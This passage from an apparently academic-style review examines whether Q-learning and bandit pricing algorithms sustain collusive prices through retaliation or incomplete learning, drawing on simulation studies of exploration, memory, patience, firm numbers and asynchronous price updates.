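As the programs explore less, they rarely leave the few states around the prices they have settled on, so their value estimates for all other states still reflect early training.

In the invented example, a profitable plan is hard to find later on. The program would have to cut its price to 1.62 and then, two periods later, charge 1.62 again instead of 1.78. If it explores in 1 percent of periods, the chance of making both random picks at the right times is about 1 in 2.25 million for any given starting period. Even then, with a learning rate of 0.15, one success would move its estimates only part of the way.

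Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reasoned that a longer list of prices should weaken coordination, because the same amount of training would be spread over more states. They trained another 1,024 pairs for each list, always for two million periods:

| Number of prices | 15 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average CI | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The direction is as predicted, but the programs with the longest lists probably learned too little either to collude or to compete, so their results are probably weak evidence about collusion. With 200 prices, a program has eight million Q-values and can update less than a third of them in two million periods. A CI of 0.23 or 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which programs with the starting values of Calvano and colleagues would charge before learning anything. The differences between pairs also almost disappeared, as the standard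 deviation of the CI fell from 0.13 to below 0.003.

Longer training gives a different result. Calvano and colleagues let their programs continue until the strategies settled, and the profit gain was still 70 percent with 100 prices to choose from. If both firms charged 1.58, the gain would be about 37 percent.

### Retaliation against price rises

A firm that wants to keep prices high has reason to punish a rival for cutting its price, but not for raising it. Epivent and Lambin (2024) found in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* that price rises also set off price wars between Q-learners. Some of their programs settled on outcomes worse than the Nash outcome and punished moves away from them.

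Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same response to price rises when they forced one program up to the monopoly price of 1.925. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51, and both prices later recovered. The rival's cut was not needed to deter the rise, because a program that raises its price alone from 1.78 to 1.925 already reduces its own profit for the period from 0.32 to 0.26.

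However, the theory does not require punishment to be selective. In Abreu's schemes, any firm that deviates alone triggers the punishment, whether it raises or cuts its price. Epivent and Lambin therefore describe punishing price increases as admissible in equilibrium. This behaviour makes the programs look less like a human cartel, but it does not show that undercutting is profitable.

The return to high prices is ambiguous for a similar reason. In 89 percent of the pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained, all 225 states lead to the same settled price or cycle, so prices must return after any disturbance. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) raises the same possibility, that programs simply return to their usual price after a shock. Training did make the return faster and more reliable. Trained pairs returned to their exact earlier prices in 99 percent of trials, after about five periods,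 while pairs with random Q-values did so in 70 percent, after about fourteen.

Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same pattern, but they took it as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. Likewise, *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* treats the low-price state that play passes through on its way back to high prices as evidence of punishment. The pattern fits both interpretations. For example, two firms that follow win-stay, lose-shift reach the high price from every state within two periods, but the rule also deters undercutting if the firms are patient enough.

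Two other tests in the audit are also less conclusive than the best-reply calculation. In one, the trained programs faced a scripted rival that started at a cooperative price and would switch permanently to the Nash price if undercut. Within four periods, 77 percent of the programs undercut it. But a program that had settled on a constant pair of prices would have kept its price if the test had started from that pair. Most of the programs were therefore probably responding to an unfamiliar state, and they could not adapt to the new rival because learning was switched off.

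In the other test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared how each program responded to its rival's last price with the response that would earn the most in a single round. The average correlation was 0.18. But a strategy that punishes price cuts need not match those single-round best responses, so the low correlation is not evidence against punishment.

### Programs that meet new partners

A program that had learned a general rule for punishing price cuts might be expected to use it against a new rival too. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing programs from different sessions. They switched off exploration but let the programs keep updating their Q-values. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time to somewhat below its old level. The researchers concluded that coordination was almost completely specific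 to the pair.

Because those programs were still learning, the recovery does not show what they had already learned. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn therefore also switched learning off in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022). Their version of the market had twenty prices and unit costs between 1 and 1.7. The original pairs reached profit gains of 0.70 to 0.87. When programs met partners that had trained separately under the same conditions, average profits fell to about the Nash level and stayed there. When the new partner also had a different cost, programs lost an average of 72 percent of the profit gain. Letting the programs learn again restored fairly high profits, but only after many periods.

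Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test in the fifteen-price market with 2,000 random matchings. The CI fell from 0.669 to 0.134.

Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, meaning that each program had learned responses that worked only with its training partner. For instance, two of their pairs had settled on the same high price but reacted quite differently to the same forced price cut. This undermines the idea that a firm could train a program in a simulation and have it collude, as soon as it enters the market, with a program it has not trained with.

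Matching programs from different pairs gives weaker evidence about the original pairs. The folk theorem allows many equilibria, and two firms that follow different ones may keep punishing each other by mistake. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tried to rule this out by matching programs from pairs that had settled on the same price, and the CI was still only 0.138. But that figure is an average over all 225 starting states. Two programs that have each learned to repeat 1.78 after both firms charged 1.78 will keep charging it against each other if they start at that price. They fail to coordinate from other states because they have not learned compatible ways of getting back to it.

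### Training without retaliation

Another way to test whether retaliation keeps prices high is to prevent it during training. Courthoud (2021) did this in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* by letting each program observe only its own past prices, in an otherwise similar market. The programs still learned to charge prices above the competitive level. Courthoud attributes the stability of these prices to self-punishment, in which a program's own later prices make a deviation costly.

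Self-punishment cannot deter a firm that optimises. A program that sees only its own past prices cannot react to its rival, so the rival could undercut it in every period without provoking a response. Patient programs with memory can therefore keep prices high without a credible threat. In experiments, Eschenbaum and colleagues found that the same restriction helped programs that had not trained together to coordinate, but only at some cost levels. They suggest that it forces programs to learn simpler patterns, which are less specific to one partner.

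Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, let the programs see both prices but penalised retaliation. Their method compares the prices a program charged after its rival priced low with those it charged after its rival priced high, over the last 500 periods. It measures the difference by the total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in how often the program charged each price in the two cases and halves the total. The distance is 0 if the program responds the same way in both cases and 1 if no price appears in both.

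For example, suppose a program charges 1.78 nine times out of ten and 1.54 the other time after a high price, and does the reverse after a low price. The distance is then (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8. In each period, the method subtracts λ times this distance from the program's profit, measured as a share of monopoly profit. With λ = 0.2, this program would lose 0.16, or 16% of monopoly profit.

Sivachandran and Paleja prove that a large enough λ rules out every outcome of Abreu's type that relies on punishment. The theorem does not guarantee competitive prices, because both programs might charge a high price regardless of what the other does. Their formula also requires λ to be at least about 1 in this market, but their experiments used values of 0.5 or less, so the evidence that weaker penalties work comes from the simulations, not the theorem.

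Without intervention, the average profit gain in those simulations was 0.88. At λ = 0.2, the penalty alone reduced it only partly. In a separate test at λ = 0.5, the rival no longer responded to a forced price cut, which confirms that a strong enough penalty can remove retaliation.

To bring prices down to the Nash level, the researchers had to give each program, every 100 periods, five invented examples in which it undercut its rival and the rival kept its price high. These examples had little effect alone, but combined with a penalty of λ = 0.2 they reduced the profit gain to 0.003.

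These results suggest that retaliation sustained some of the increase in prices, and that much of the rest persisted because the programs failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. The combined treatment prevents high prices, but the experiment does not cleanly separate the two causes. The penalty changes the profits the programs learn from, so it could lower prices by disturbing their learning in other ways. The invented examples would also encourage undercutting whether or not a real rival would retaliate.

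### A decisive test

Researchers could settle whether retaliation deters a firm that optimises by applying the best-reply calculation to about a thousand pairs of programs trained under the original stopping rule. If the best plan gained almost nothing in most pairs, the punishment view would be right about this market. If the gain stayed near 10 percent, the trained programs would be about as easy to exploit as rivals that never react.

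An exact calculation is feasible because the programs have only 225 states. For programs that use neural networks, Courthoud approximates it by freezing one program and retraining the other. When the pair had been colluding, the retrained program learned to exploit its partner with a strategy more complex than a single price cut. When the pair had been pricing competitively, retraining brought no gain. A gain shows that the old strategy was not a best reply, but the lack of one doesn't prove that it was, because retraining can also miss the best strategy.

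## Do high prices survive continued exploration and more time?

A firm may let its pricing program keep learning after training instead of freezing it. High prices could then persist however long the programs keep learning, or they could eventually fall to the competitive level.

Most simulations cannot distinguish between the two because they let exploration die out. This is practical, since programs that keep exploring might never meet the usual stopping rule. But once exploration ends, the programs stop learning about the prices they do not charge. Janusz Meylahn and Maximilian Schäfer argue in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* that real firms may need to keep exploring because demand and rivals' programs change over time.

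Whether pricing programs keep exploring can determine whether high prices last. Zhang Xu and Wei Zhao prove in the 2026 version of *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* that two memoryless programs that never explore end up repeating one shared price, which can be any price on their list. If the same programs keep exploring at a very low rate, in the long run they charge the Nash price nearly all the time.

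### Why only the Nash price is stable without memory

The theorem covers the two-price market and markets in which the firm with the lower price serves all customers. Each program explores with a small constant probability ε. The long-run share of time that the programs spend away from the Nash price approaches zero as ε does, so the Nash outcome is the only stochastically stable one. A companion paper extends the analysis to logit demand and Cournot competition.

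The proof depends on how many experiments it takes to leave each outcome. Once both programs value the Nash price correctly, a program that tries a higher price alone loses customers and returns to the Nash price. The pair can leave only if both try higher prices in the same period, which has probability of order ε². A single experiment, with probability of order ε, can end any other settled price. With ε = 0.001, a joint experiment happens roughly once in a million periods and a single one roughly once in a thousand.

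But a single experiment might lead only to another high price, so Xu and Zhao also had to show that a chain of such experiments leads to the Nash price from any starting point. For example, suppose two firms sell identical goods that cost nothing to produce. One customer per period buys from the cheaper firm, and the firms share the sale if their prices are equal. Prices run from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and δ = 0.9. Both firms charge 0.8, so each earns 0.4 per period and values that price at 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4.

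1. Firm 1 experiments with 0.7 and wins the sale. If this raises its value for 0.7 above 4, it keeps charging 0.7. Firm 2 now sells nothing at 0.8, and its value for 0.8 falls until another price looks better. If that price is below 0.7, firm 1 starts losing sales in turn.
2. At some point a firm may undercut too far. Suppose firm 2 still values 0.2 at 3.8 and switches to it. It wins every sale, but 0.2 per period is worth only 2, so its value for 0.2 falls. Firm 1 sells nothing, so the value of its price falls too. Both firms abandon their prices and may jump back to high ones.
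3. Prices may now be where they started, but the Q-values are not. While a program charges its preferred price, only the value of that price changes, so the program abandons it only after its value has fallen. Firm 2 therefore values 0.2 less than before. After enough of these cycles, one firm may value every price above 0.1 at less than 0.5, which is the least that charging 0.1 forever can be worth. That firm then stays at 0.1, and its rival learns to do the same.
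4. Exploration can undo this progress. If firm 2 tries 0.2 while both firms are back at 0.8, Q-learning moves its value for 0.2 towards 0.2 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.8. That is the right value for charging 0.2 once and then returning to 0.8. But if the high price later collapses, the value of 0.2 does not adjust, and 0.2 again looks far more profitable than it is.

So the programs move towards competition when they try a profitable undercut, but can move away from it when they try an unprofitable price. The inflation in the last step depends on the discount factor δ. At δ = 0, the value of 0.2 would move towards its actual profit of 0.2.

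### How long competition takes

Xu and Zhao tested the theorem in a market with 100 prices and an exploration rate of one in ten billion. At that rate the programs settle again after each experiment, so the time to reach competition depends on how many experiments they need. The programs reached the Nash price, but the time this took grew faster than exponentially with the discount factor. For some settings it was too long to simulate.

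The delay largely disappeared when the researchers prevented at least one of the two programs from trying unprofitable prices. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the market and the learning rule stayed the same. Firms would find this restriction hard to apply, since predicting which experiments would be profitable requires some information about demand and the rival's price.

To explain the delay, Xu and Zhao treat learning as a random walk of L steps that ends at the Nash price. Each experiment moves the programs one step forward with probability p, moves them one step back with probability q, or leaves them where they are. At the starting point they cannot move further back. If p and q differ, the expected number of experiments is

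L/(p − q) + q/(p − q)²·[(q/p)ᴸ − 1].

The difference p − q is the drift. If it is positive, the expected time grows roughly in proportion to L, but if it is negative, the time grows exponentially. Some invented values show how much this matters:

| Length of the walk | p = 0.3, q = 0.2 | p = 0.2, q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 180 | about 99,500 |
| 40 steps | 380 | about 332 million |

The learning rate and the discount factor affect both the length and the drift. Rewriting the Q-learning rule shows why. When a program charges a price and earns π, the value of that price changes by

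α(1 − δ)·[π/(1 − δ) − Q] + αδ·[max Q − Q].

The α(1 − δ) term moves a price's value towards what the price would be worth if the program kept earning π. The αδ term moves it towards the value of the best price, and is zero unless the program is exploring. A larger α(1 − δ) makes the corrections larger and the walk shorter. When both programs explore at random, a larger αδ increases the inflation and worsens the drift.

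A higher discount factor therefore delays competition by both lengthening the walk and worsening the drift. With the common settings α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, α(1 − δ) is 0.0075 and αδ is 0.1425. At δ = 0.5, both would be 0.075.

A lower learning rate lengthens the walk but improves the drift. At δ = 0.75, lowering the learning rate first delayed competition, then sharply hastened it as the drift turned positive, and finally delayed it again as the walk grew longer. At δ = 0.5 and 0.25, lowering it only delayed competition, because the drift turned positive while the walk was still short, so the improvement was too small to offset the extra length.

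The random walk is a simplification. Xu and Zhao could not observe its length and probabilities directly in the simulations, so they inferred them from average convergence times. They assumed that the length depends only on α(1 − δ), and the probabilities only on αδ and how the programs explore. The model still predicted the results of new simulations well, including some with parameter values outside the range used to fit it.

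These long delays are compatible with the nearly competitive prices that Calvano and colleagues' memoryless programs charge. Xu and Zhao study exploration so rare that the programs settle between experiments. Heavy early exploration, by contrast, can bring a pair of programs to the Nash price before exploration fades, and single experiments then cannot move them away from it.

Their theory also explains spontaneous coupling, the cycles that Banchio and Mantegazza found in the investment game, differently. Banchio and Mantegazza's approximation implies that less exploration leads to more cooperation. But when Xu and Zhao reduced ε from 0.1 to 0.00001, cooperation became rarer for values of g, the factor by which the shared pool grows, up to 1.6. Lowering the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005 should have brought the simulations closer to the approximation, yet it made cooperation harder to sustain.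 At the lower rate, the programs eventually stopped investing even at g = 1.87, where a player who keeps the money while the other invests earns 3.87, compared with 3.74 if both invest.

The approximation fails here because it uses average updates, so two programs that start with identical values always have identical values. In reality, the two programs' updates differ, and the difference can grow until the pair reaches the competitive outcome. Coupling may therefore last a long time without being permanent.

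### When programs avoid costly experiments

The stability of the Nash price also depends on the exploration rule. An ε-greedy program is as likely to try a price with a very low Q-value as one with a Q-value just below the highest. Under the temperature rule from Waltman and Kaymak's theorem, how hard it is to leave an outcome depends on the gaps between Q-values as well as on the number of experiments.

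Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, works out which outcomes are stochastically stable for memoryless programs as exploration vanishes. Under ε-greedy exploration, only joint defection, the equivalent of two low prices, is stable. Under the temperature rule, joint cooperation can be stable too, depending on a closed-form condition on the learning rate and the payoffs. The results also cover two programs that explore by different rules.

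The temperature rule can favour high prices because the Q-values of low prices fall while the programs are charging them. If the programs later settle on a high price, the Q-values of low prices are so low that the programs rarely try them. For memoryless learners, the long-run outcome can therefore depend on how the programmer implements exploration, even when the market is the same.

### Learners with memory that never settle

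Memory introduces equilibria with high prices, so the result for memoryless programs may not hold for programs with memory. Meylahn and Schäfer study Q-learners that remember one period, play a prisoner's dilemma, and keep both their exploration rate and their learning rate constant. These programs never settle permanently on one pair of strategies. If the learning rate is low enough, they keep returning to every pair in which each strategy is a best reply to some strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measure the share of time the programs spend in each pair.

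Win-stay, lose-shift works well under continued exploration because it soon restores the high price after an accidental cut. The trigger strategy does not work well under exploration, and it almost never appeared in the simulations.

To predict whether high or low prices dominate, Meylahn and Schäfer compare how easily learning errors can disrupt two strategies, win-stay, lose-shift and "always low". In each state, a program follows its strategy as long as the prescribed price has the higher Q-value. The strategy is most vulnerable in the state where the gap between the two Q-values is smallest, because a smaller error can reverse their ranking there. They predict that programs will spend more time playing the strategy whose smallest gap is larger.

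Let T be a firm's profit when it undercuts alone, R its profit when both price high, P its profit when both price low, and S its profit when its rival undercuts it. Win-stay, lose-shift has the larger minimum gap if

δ > 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)·[2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)]}.

For example, if T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1 and S = 0, the threshold is 0.54 at ε = 0.1 and 0.71 at ε = 0.2. More exploration requires more patience. The learning rate does not appear in the formula.

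Meylahn and Schäfer tested this boundary on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, running each from ten starting points for 200 million periods. In many of these markets, the programs spent most of their time in cooperative strategies. They measured the boundary's accuracy with the macro F1 score, which is the average of one score for cooperation and one for defection. Each combines the share of predictions of that outcome that were correct with the share of actual cases that the rule identified. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always predicts the same outcome scores at most 0.5. The boundary scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on the main measures.

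The boundary was best at predicting when both programs would price low most of the time, with a score of about 0.95. It scored only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting when both would price high at least half the time. Near and above the boundary, the programs often chose different prices, and each undercut the other about equally often. Exploration also causes even a pair that always follows win-stay, lose-shift to price low sometimes. The boundary is therefore a better guide to where low prices stop dominating than to where steady high prices begin.

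The test also covers only fast learning and frequent exploration (rates of at least 0.1 for both) and discount factors of at most 0.85. At higher discount factors, the time shares often still depended on the starting point after 200 million periods, or about 23,000 years if prices were set hourly.

The result fits an earlier finding in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) that random fluctuations in learning doubled the final rate of cooperation between programs with one period of memory, to as much as 80 percent. Noise can help a pair of programs with memory leave the competitive equilibrium and find a forgiving strategy, whereas random experiments eventually lead memoryless ε-greedy programs to the Nash price.

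### The two-price market under different schedules

In the two-price market, whether high prices survive depends on memory, exploration and the time horizon. Without memory, and with rare ε-greedy exploration, the firms spend nearly all their time at the Nash price in the long run. With memory, the competing strategies can be compared by their smallest gaps. With almost no exploration, the smallest gap is 0.105 for "always low" and 0.1146·δ − 0.0304 for win-stay, lose-shift, where δ is the discount factor. The gap for win-stay, lose-shift stays below 0.085 even for the most patient firms, so the comparison predicts that low prices dominate at every discount factor.

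Yet when den Boer and colleagues let exploration fade in this market, far more runs ended in win-stay, lose-shift than in "always low". Fading exploration may have preserved high prices that would not otherwise have lasted. Alternatively, the boundary may be wrong here, because it is based only on how hard each strategy is to leave, not on how easily the programs reach it. The boundary is also untested at the discount factor of 0.95 that den Boer and colleagues used. Running their programs with a low, constant exploration rate would help decide between these explanations.

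Even a temporary high price can last long enough to matter. If memoryless programs need 10,000 experiments to reach competitive prices and explore in one period out of a thousand, they take about ten million periods, which is more than 1,100 years if prices are set hourly. Meylahn and Schäfer point out that the harm to customers depends on both the level of a high price and how long it lasts. Faster learning does not necessarily shorten the time that prices stay high, since the profits of Frick's actor-critic programs first fell towards the Nash level and then rose again.

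### When firms choose how much to explore

Researchers usually set the exploration rate themselves, but firms would choose their own. Ivan Conjeaud's *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* studies two firms that each choose a constant exploration rate ε for a memoryless Q-learner and care only about its long-run average profit. Its theorem states that both firms earn more than the Nash profit in every equilibrium of the game in which they choose these rates.

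The proof starts with a program that never explores competing against one that does. Both eventually learn to prefer the Nash price, but the exploring program keeps trying higher prices, which costs it profit and benefits its rival. The program that never explores therefore earns more than the Nash profit. Any firm earning the Nash profit or less could earn more by not exploring, so in equilibrium every firm must earn more than the Nash profit. Consistent with the first step of the proof, both programs in Lambin's simulations of market entry reached the Nash price when the incumbent had stopped exploring and only the newcomer explored.

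If neither program explores, some starting values lock both into a high price, so their average profit also exceeds the Nash profit. A firm that began to explore would lose this advantage, so it is an equilibrium for neither firm to explore. The theorem counts any profit above the Nash profit as collusive, however small the difference, so it does not show that prices are far above the competitive level.

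Conjeaud also simulated 1,600 pairs of exploration rates in the logit market with fifteen prices. In the only equilibrium besides zero exploration, both firms explored more than would maximise their joint profit. This may be because, in simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, the program that explores more discovers sooner that undercutting is profitable, and it exploits its rival until the rival discovers this too. Each firm therefore has a reason to explore more than its rival, but too much exploration prevents the phases of high prices. With more sellers, each has less effect on the overall level of cooperation, so firms explore more and profits move closer to the Nash level.

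This partly agrees with Carissimo and colleagues, whose designers also chose frequent exploration and ended up with prices only slightly above the competitive level. The result may change if firms can choose something other than the exploration rate. In *Learned Collusion* (2023), Compte lets firms bias their programs towards particular actions. The biases that are stable in equilibrium strongly favour cooperation in a wide range of games, whatever the initial Q-values.

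### Algorithms that average past profits

Firms may also use bandit algorithms, which do not include future profits when they estimate the value of the price just charged. They therefore avoid the inflated estimates that delay competition between memoryless Q-learners. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* examines bandit algorithms when each one's only feedback is its own profit.

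The paper proves that mean-based algorithms, which rarely choose a price whose average profit is clearly lower than another's, end up at or next to the Nash price in markets with identical firms. The result covers linear demand and markets where the cheapest seller serves everyone, even if profits are noisy or sellers start at different times. The algorithms abandon prices step by step, much like Nisan and Zerah's domination-avoiding algorithms. The proof does not cover logit demand or establish how long convergence takes. One covered algorithm, a version of Exp3, reduces its exploration so slowly that the researchers consider it impractical.

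They therefore tested four more practical algorithms with 21 prices in five markets, including two with logit demand. After 250,000 periods, three of them had reached roughly the Nash price: a faster version of Exp3, ε-greedy exploration, and Thompson sampling, which chooses prices by sampling from its current probability distributions over their profits. Only UCB, which keeps returning to prices it has rarely tried, sustained clearly higher prices. It did so only when both sellers used it, and the outcome still varied greatly between runs. When UCB competed with a different algorithm, prices ended at or only slightly above the Nash level. With more than three UCB sellers, the price increase was much smaller.

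## Do patience, memory and market structure work as the theory says?

Another way to test the explanations is to change one feature of a market at a time and compare the effect on prices with what repeated-game theory predicts. The main predictions are:

- High prices can last only if the discount factor is above the critical value.
- Firms without memory charge the Nash price. For firms that can already punish, more memory cannot hurt, because they can ignore it.
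- Collusion becomes harder with more firms, because undercutting becomes more tempting.
- Collusion becomes harder when firms learn of price cuts late or inaccurately.
- If firms can see that demand is temporarily high, undercutting becomes more tempting, so impatient firms have to lower their prices in booms.

Since the theory also allows patient firms to compete, the clearest evidence against it is high prices in conditions that rule out collusion.

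### Patience

For *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, published in August 2026, Nicolas Eschenbaum and Janusz Meylahn trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learners in the logit market with fifteen prices. Each program had one period of memory and trained for a million periods. The average profit gain rose with the discount factor:

| Discount factor δ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
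|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average profit gain | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Profits rise with patience, as predicted, but they do not jump near the critical discount factor, which is about 0.40 in this market. At δ = 0.5, where a trigger strategy could already sustain the monopoly price, the programs earned little more than at 0.1. Calvano and colleagues also found a gradual change in their simulations. The profit gain fell from over 80 percent at δ = 0.95 to 16 percent at 0.35, and it began falling well above 0.40. Below 0.35 the gain rose slightly again, contrary to the theory. They suspect this is because δ also affects learning. A lower δ gives each new profit more weight relative to old estimates, which can disrupt learning while the rival is still exploring.

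This side effect makes it hard to tell why patient programs charge more. A higher δ makes future punishment more costly, but it also slows the discovery that undercutting pays. The earlier example of ten undercuts, where δ was 0, shows this for programs that cannot punish at all. With a higher δ, a program's values for the two prices start at 0.3375/(1 − δ) and 0.2229/(1 − δ), while the true advantage of a single undercut stays at 0.0304. The program therefore has a larger mistake to correct:

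| Discount factor δ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial gap between the two values | 0.115 | 0.229 | 2.292 |
| Undercuts needed | 10 | 14 | 27 |

Patience thus makes high prices last longer here without any threat of retaliation, just as it delays competition between memoryless programs that keep exploring. A profit gain that rises with δ fits both the punishment view and the incomplete-learning view.

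Eschenbaum and Meylahn also looked for signs of punishment by mapping the trained strategies, as Calvano and colleagues had. For each pair of past prices outside the settled play, they counted how many of the 225 pairs lead through it on the way back to the settled prices. A very high count means that nearly all deviations lead through that pair, as they would if it were a punishment. The correlation between a run's highest count and its profit gain was only 0.06 at δ = 0.1 but 0.73 at δ = 0.95. Among the runs at δ = 0.95 with a profit gain above 0.8, the median highest count was 223 out of a possible 224.

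This pattern suggests that patient programs learn to punish, but it could have another cause. Two programs may charge the same middling price in almost every unfamiliar state only because they kept that price from early training. Nearly all deviations would then lead through that pair of prices. The count uses only the links between states, so it cannot distinguish a learned punishment from a price left over from early training.

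The result also holds for Decentralized Q-learning, a variant of Q-learning that provably reaches an equilibrium in certain games. Its average profit gain rose from −0.03 at δ = 0.1 to 0.56 at δ = 0.9. This slightly favours an explanation based on equilibrium. However, the proof requires more data per update as δ rises, and the amount stayed fixed in this experiment, so the algorithm failed to converge at the highest values of δ, where the gains were largest.

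### Humans and algorithms in the same game

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learners with people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation corresponds to charging the high price. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 50, and the cooperator earned 12. Each player earned 25 if both defected and a reward R of 32, 40 or 48 if both cooperated. The discount factor δ was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95, which gave twelve combinations of R and δ. For human players, δ was the probability that the game would continue for another round.

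For a trigger strategy, the critical discount factor is (50 − R)/(50 − 25), or 0.72, 0.40 and 0.08 for the three rewards. Cooperation is therefore possible in equilibrium for every combination except R = 32 with δ = 0.5. When both the reward and the discount factor were low, algorithms with the learning settings of Calvano and colleagues never cooperated, whereas people occasionally did, so the algorithms followed the theory more closely in this case.

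People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve combinations, and significantly more in eight. When the algorithms explored more, they cooperated more than people in games where both R and δ were very high, but people still cooperated more at low and intermediate values. The comparison therefore depends partly on how much time the algorithms are given to learn, and it does not support a general claim that algorithms collude more readily than people.

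People and algorithms also used different strategies to cooperate. People mostly used the trigger strategy and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The algorithms also used tit-for-tat, but they almost never used the trigger strategy when the same two programs trained together throughout. Instead, they often used win-stay, lose-shift or what Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players defected. Two programs that follow win-shift, lose-shift alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection.

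Punishment cannot explain this alternation. Suppose one program defects when both would have cooperated. It earns 50 instead of R. Both programs defect in the next round, as they would have anyway, and cooperate again in the round after that. Defecting in every cooperative round is therefore profitable at any discount factor. A program that keeps cooperating must undervalue defection, perhaps because it has seldom visited the state that defection leads to.

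The strategies also changed with the training method. When programs switched partners within a larger group between repeated games, the win-shift, lose-shift strategy disappeared and the trigger strategy became common. The payoffs and discount factors were the same, so the theory does not explain the change.

### More firms, unequal firms and longer memories

In the logit market, Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain fell from 85 percent with two firms to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. Punishments became longer and generally harsher as the number of firms grew. According to a review they cite, early laboratory experiments often found tacit collusion between two human sellers, rarely among three and almost never among four or more, although some later experiments found more collusion. The gain seems to fall more slowly for algorithms than for people.

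The theory predicts that collusion gets harder with more firms, but it does not explain a drop this large at δ = 0.95. In the textbook market with identical products, twenty firms can sustain the monopoly price at that discount factor.

Part of the drop occurs because each program has more to learn when there are more firms. With fifteen prices and one period of memory, a program's table has 3,375 entries with two firms, about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four. If the exploration schedule stays the same, random exploration visits an average entry about twenty times with two firms, once with three and 0.05 times with four. When Calvano and colleagues let three programs explore more and lowered their learning rate, the profit gain rose from 64 to about 75 percent, which reversed about half of the drop. The programs also played best replies more often.

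As in the two-price market, more exploration helped patient programs with memory keep prices high. The result for four firms is harder to interpret because random exploration never reaches most of the table, so many of the programs' responses may still reflect their starting values.

A longer memory creates the same difficulty. Two firms that remember two periods need tables as large as those of four firms that remember one, so the same amount of training gives each program much less experience with each entry. Lower prices with a longer memory would therefore not show that it makes collusion less sustainable. Calvano and colleagues also suggest that one period of memory may be less restrictive than it sounds, because the many possible price pairs can partly substitute for a longer history.

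Unequal costs reduced the profit gain only moderately, from 85 percent when costs were equal to 71 percent when one firm's unit cost was 1 and the other's was 0.25. The programs still coordinated, although economists often expect unequal firms to struggle to agree on both a price level and a division of profits. Their prices favoured the less efficient firm, whose ratio of profit to Nash profit was 1.44 times the efficient firm's ratio. Maximising joint profit would have required the efficient firm to sell more, but the firms had no way to compensate each other.

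The profit gain also stayed above 77 percent when the products became perfect substitutes. The theory is ambiguous about the effect of closer substitutes, because they make undercutting more profitable and punishment more severe. For two patient firms, the critical discount factor stays well below 0.95 whether or not the products are perfect substitutes, so the theory gives no reason to expect collusion to collapse.

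### When firms change prices at different times

Most simulations make all firms choose new prices at the same moment. Ivan Conjeaud, Gaspard Abel and Argyris Kalogeratos relaxed this assumption in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*. Their firms change prices at random times, and whenever one does, the other does too with probability q. At q = 1 the firms always change prices at the same time, and at q = 0 their timing is independent.

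Asynchrony here refers to when firms change their prices. Some economists use "asynchronous updating" to mean the opposite of counterfactual updating: a program revises only the value of the price it charged. The programs in this experiment revise only that value at every level of q.

For memoryless programs, the theory predicts competition regardless of timing. At q = 0, profits were close to the competitive level, as predicted. Profits rose with q, provided the programs rarely explored. The linked-error view explains this well, because coupled programs have to return to the high price together. If only one program can move, it raises its price alone, loses customers and soon lowers it again.

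The researchers tested this explanation in the two-price version of the market. They let two memoryless programs change prices at the same time 100,000 times, then switched them to independent timing. Before the switch, the programs alternated between phases of high and low prices. Afterwards, their values declined and they priced low most of the time. The market and the learning rule stayed the same, so the experiment supports the idea that these programs' high prices depend on changing prices at the same time.

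For programs with memory, the effect depended on what they could observe. When each program could see its rival's current price while choosing its own, the profit gain remained very high even at q = 0, and the programs still reacted consistently to price cuts. When a program could see only the rival's average price since its own last change, high profits and clear retaliation appeared only if the firms usually moved together.

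This agrees with the theory's prediction about monitoring. A patient firm can still deter a price cut if it reacts a little late, but it can't tell from an average when the cut happened or how deep it was. Poor information removed most signs of punishment, but at low values of q, profits in the second version were still slightly above what random pricing would earn, and random pricing earns well above the competitive level in this market. The evidence is thin, with ten training runs for each value of q.

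### Booms and downturns

Firms may also misread one another when demand changes. In the logit market, Calvano and colleagues added random demand shocks that the programs could not see before choosing a price. The profit gain fell from 85 to 80 percent with moderate shocks and to 70 percent with larger ones. The theory also predicts that such shocks would hinder collusion.

The theory makes a more unusual prediction when firms can see demand before setting prices. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, tested it with two firms that sell identical products and have no costs. The firm with the lower price p sells θ − p units, and if prices are equal, the firms share the market. Demand θ is 6 in a downturn and 10 in a boom, with equal probability each period. The monopoly price is 3 in a downturn, which gives each firm a profit of 4.5, and 5 in a boom, which gives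 each firm 12.5.

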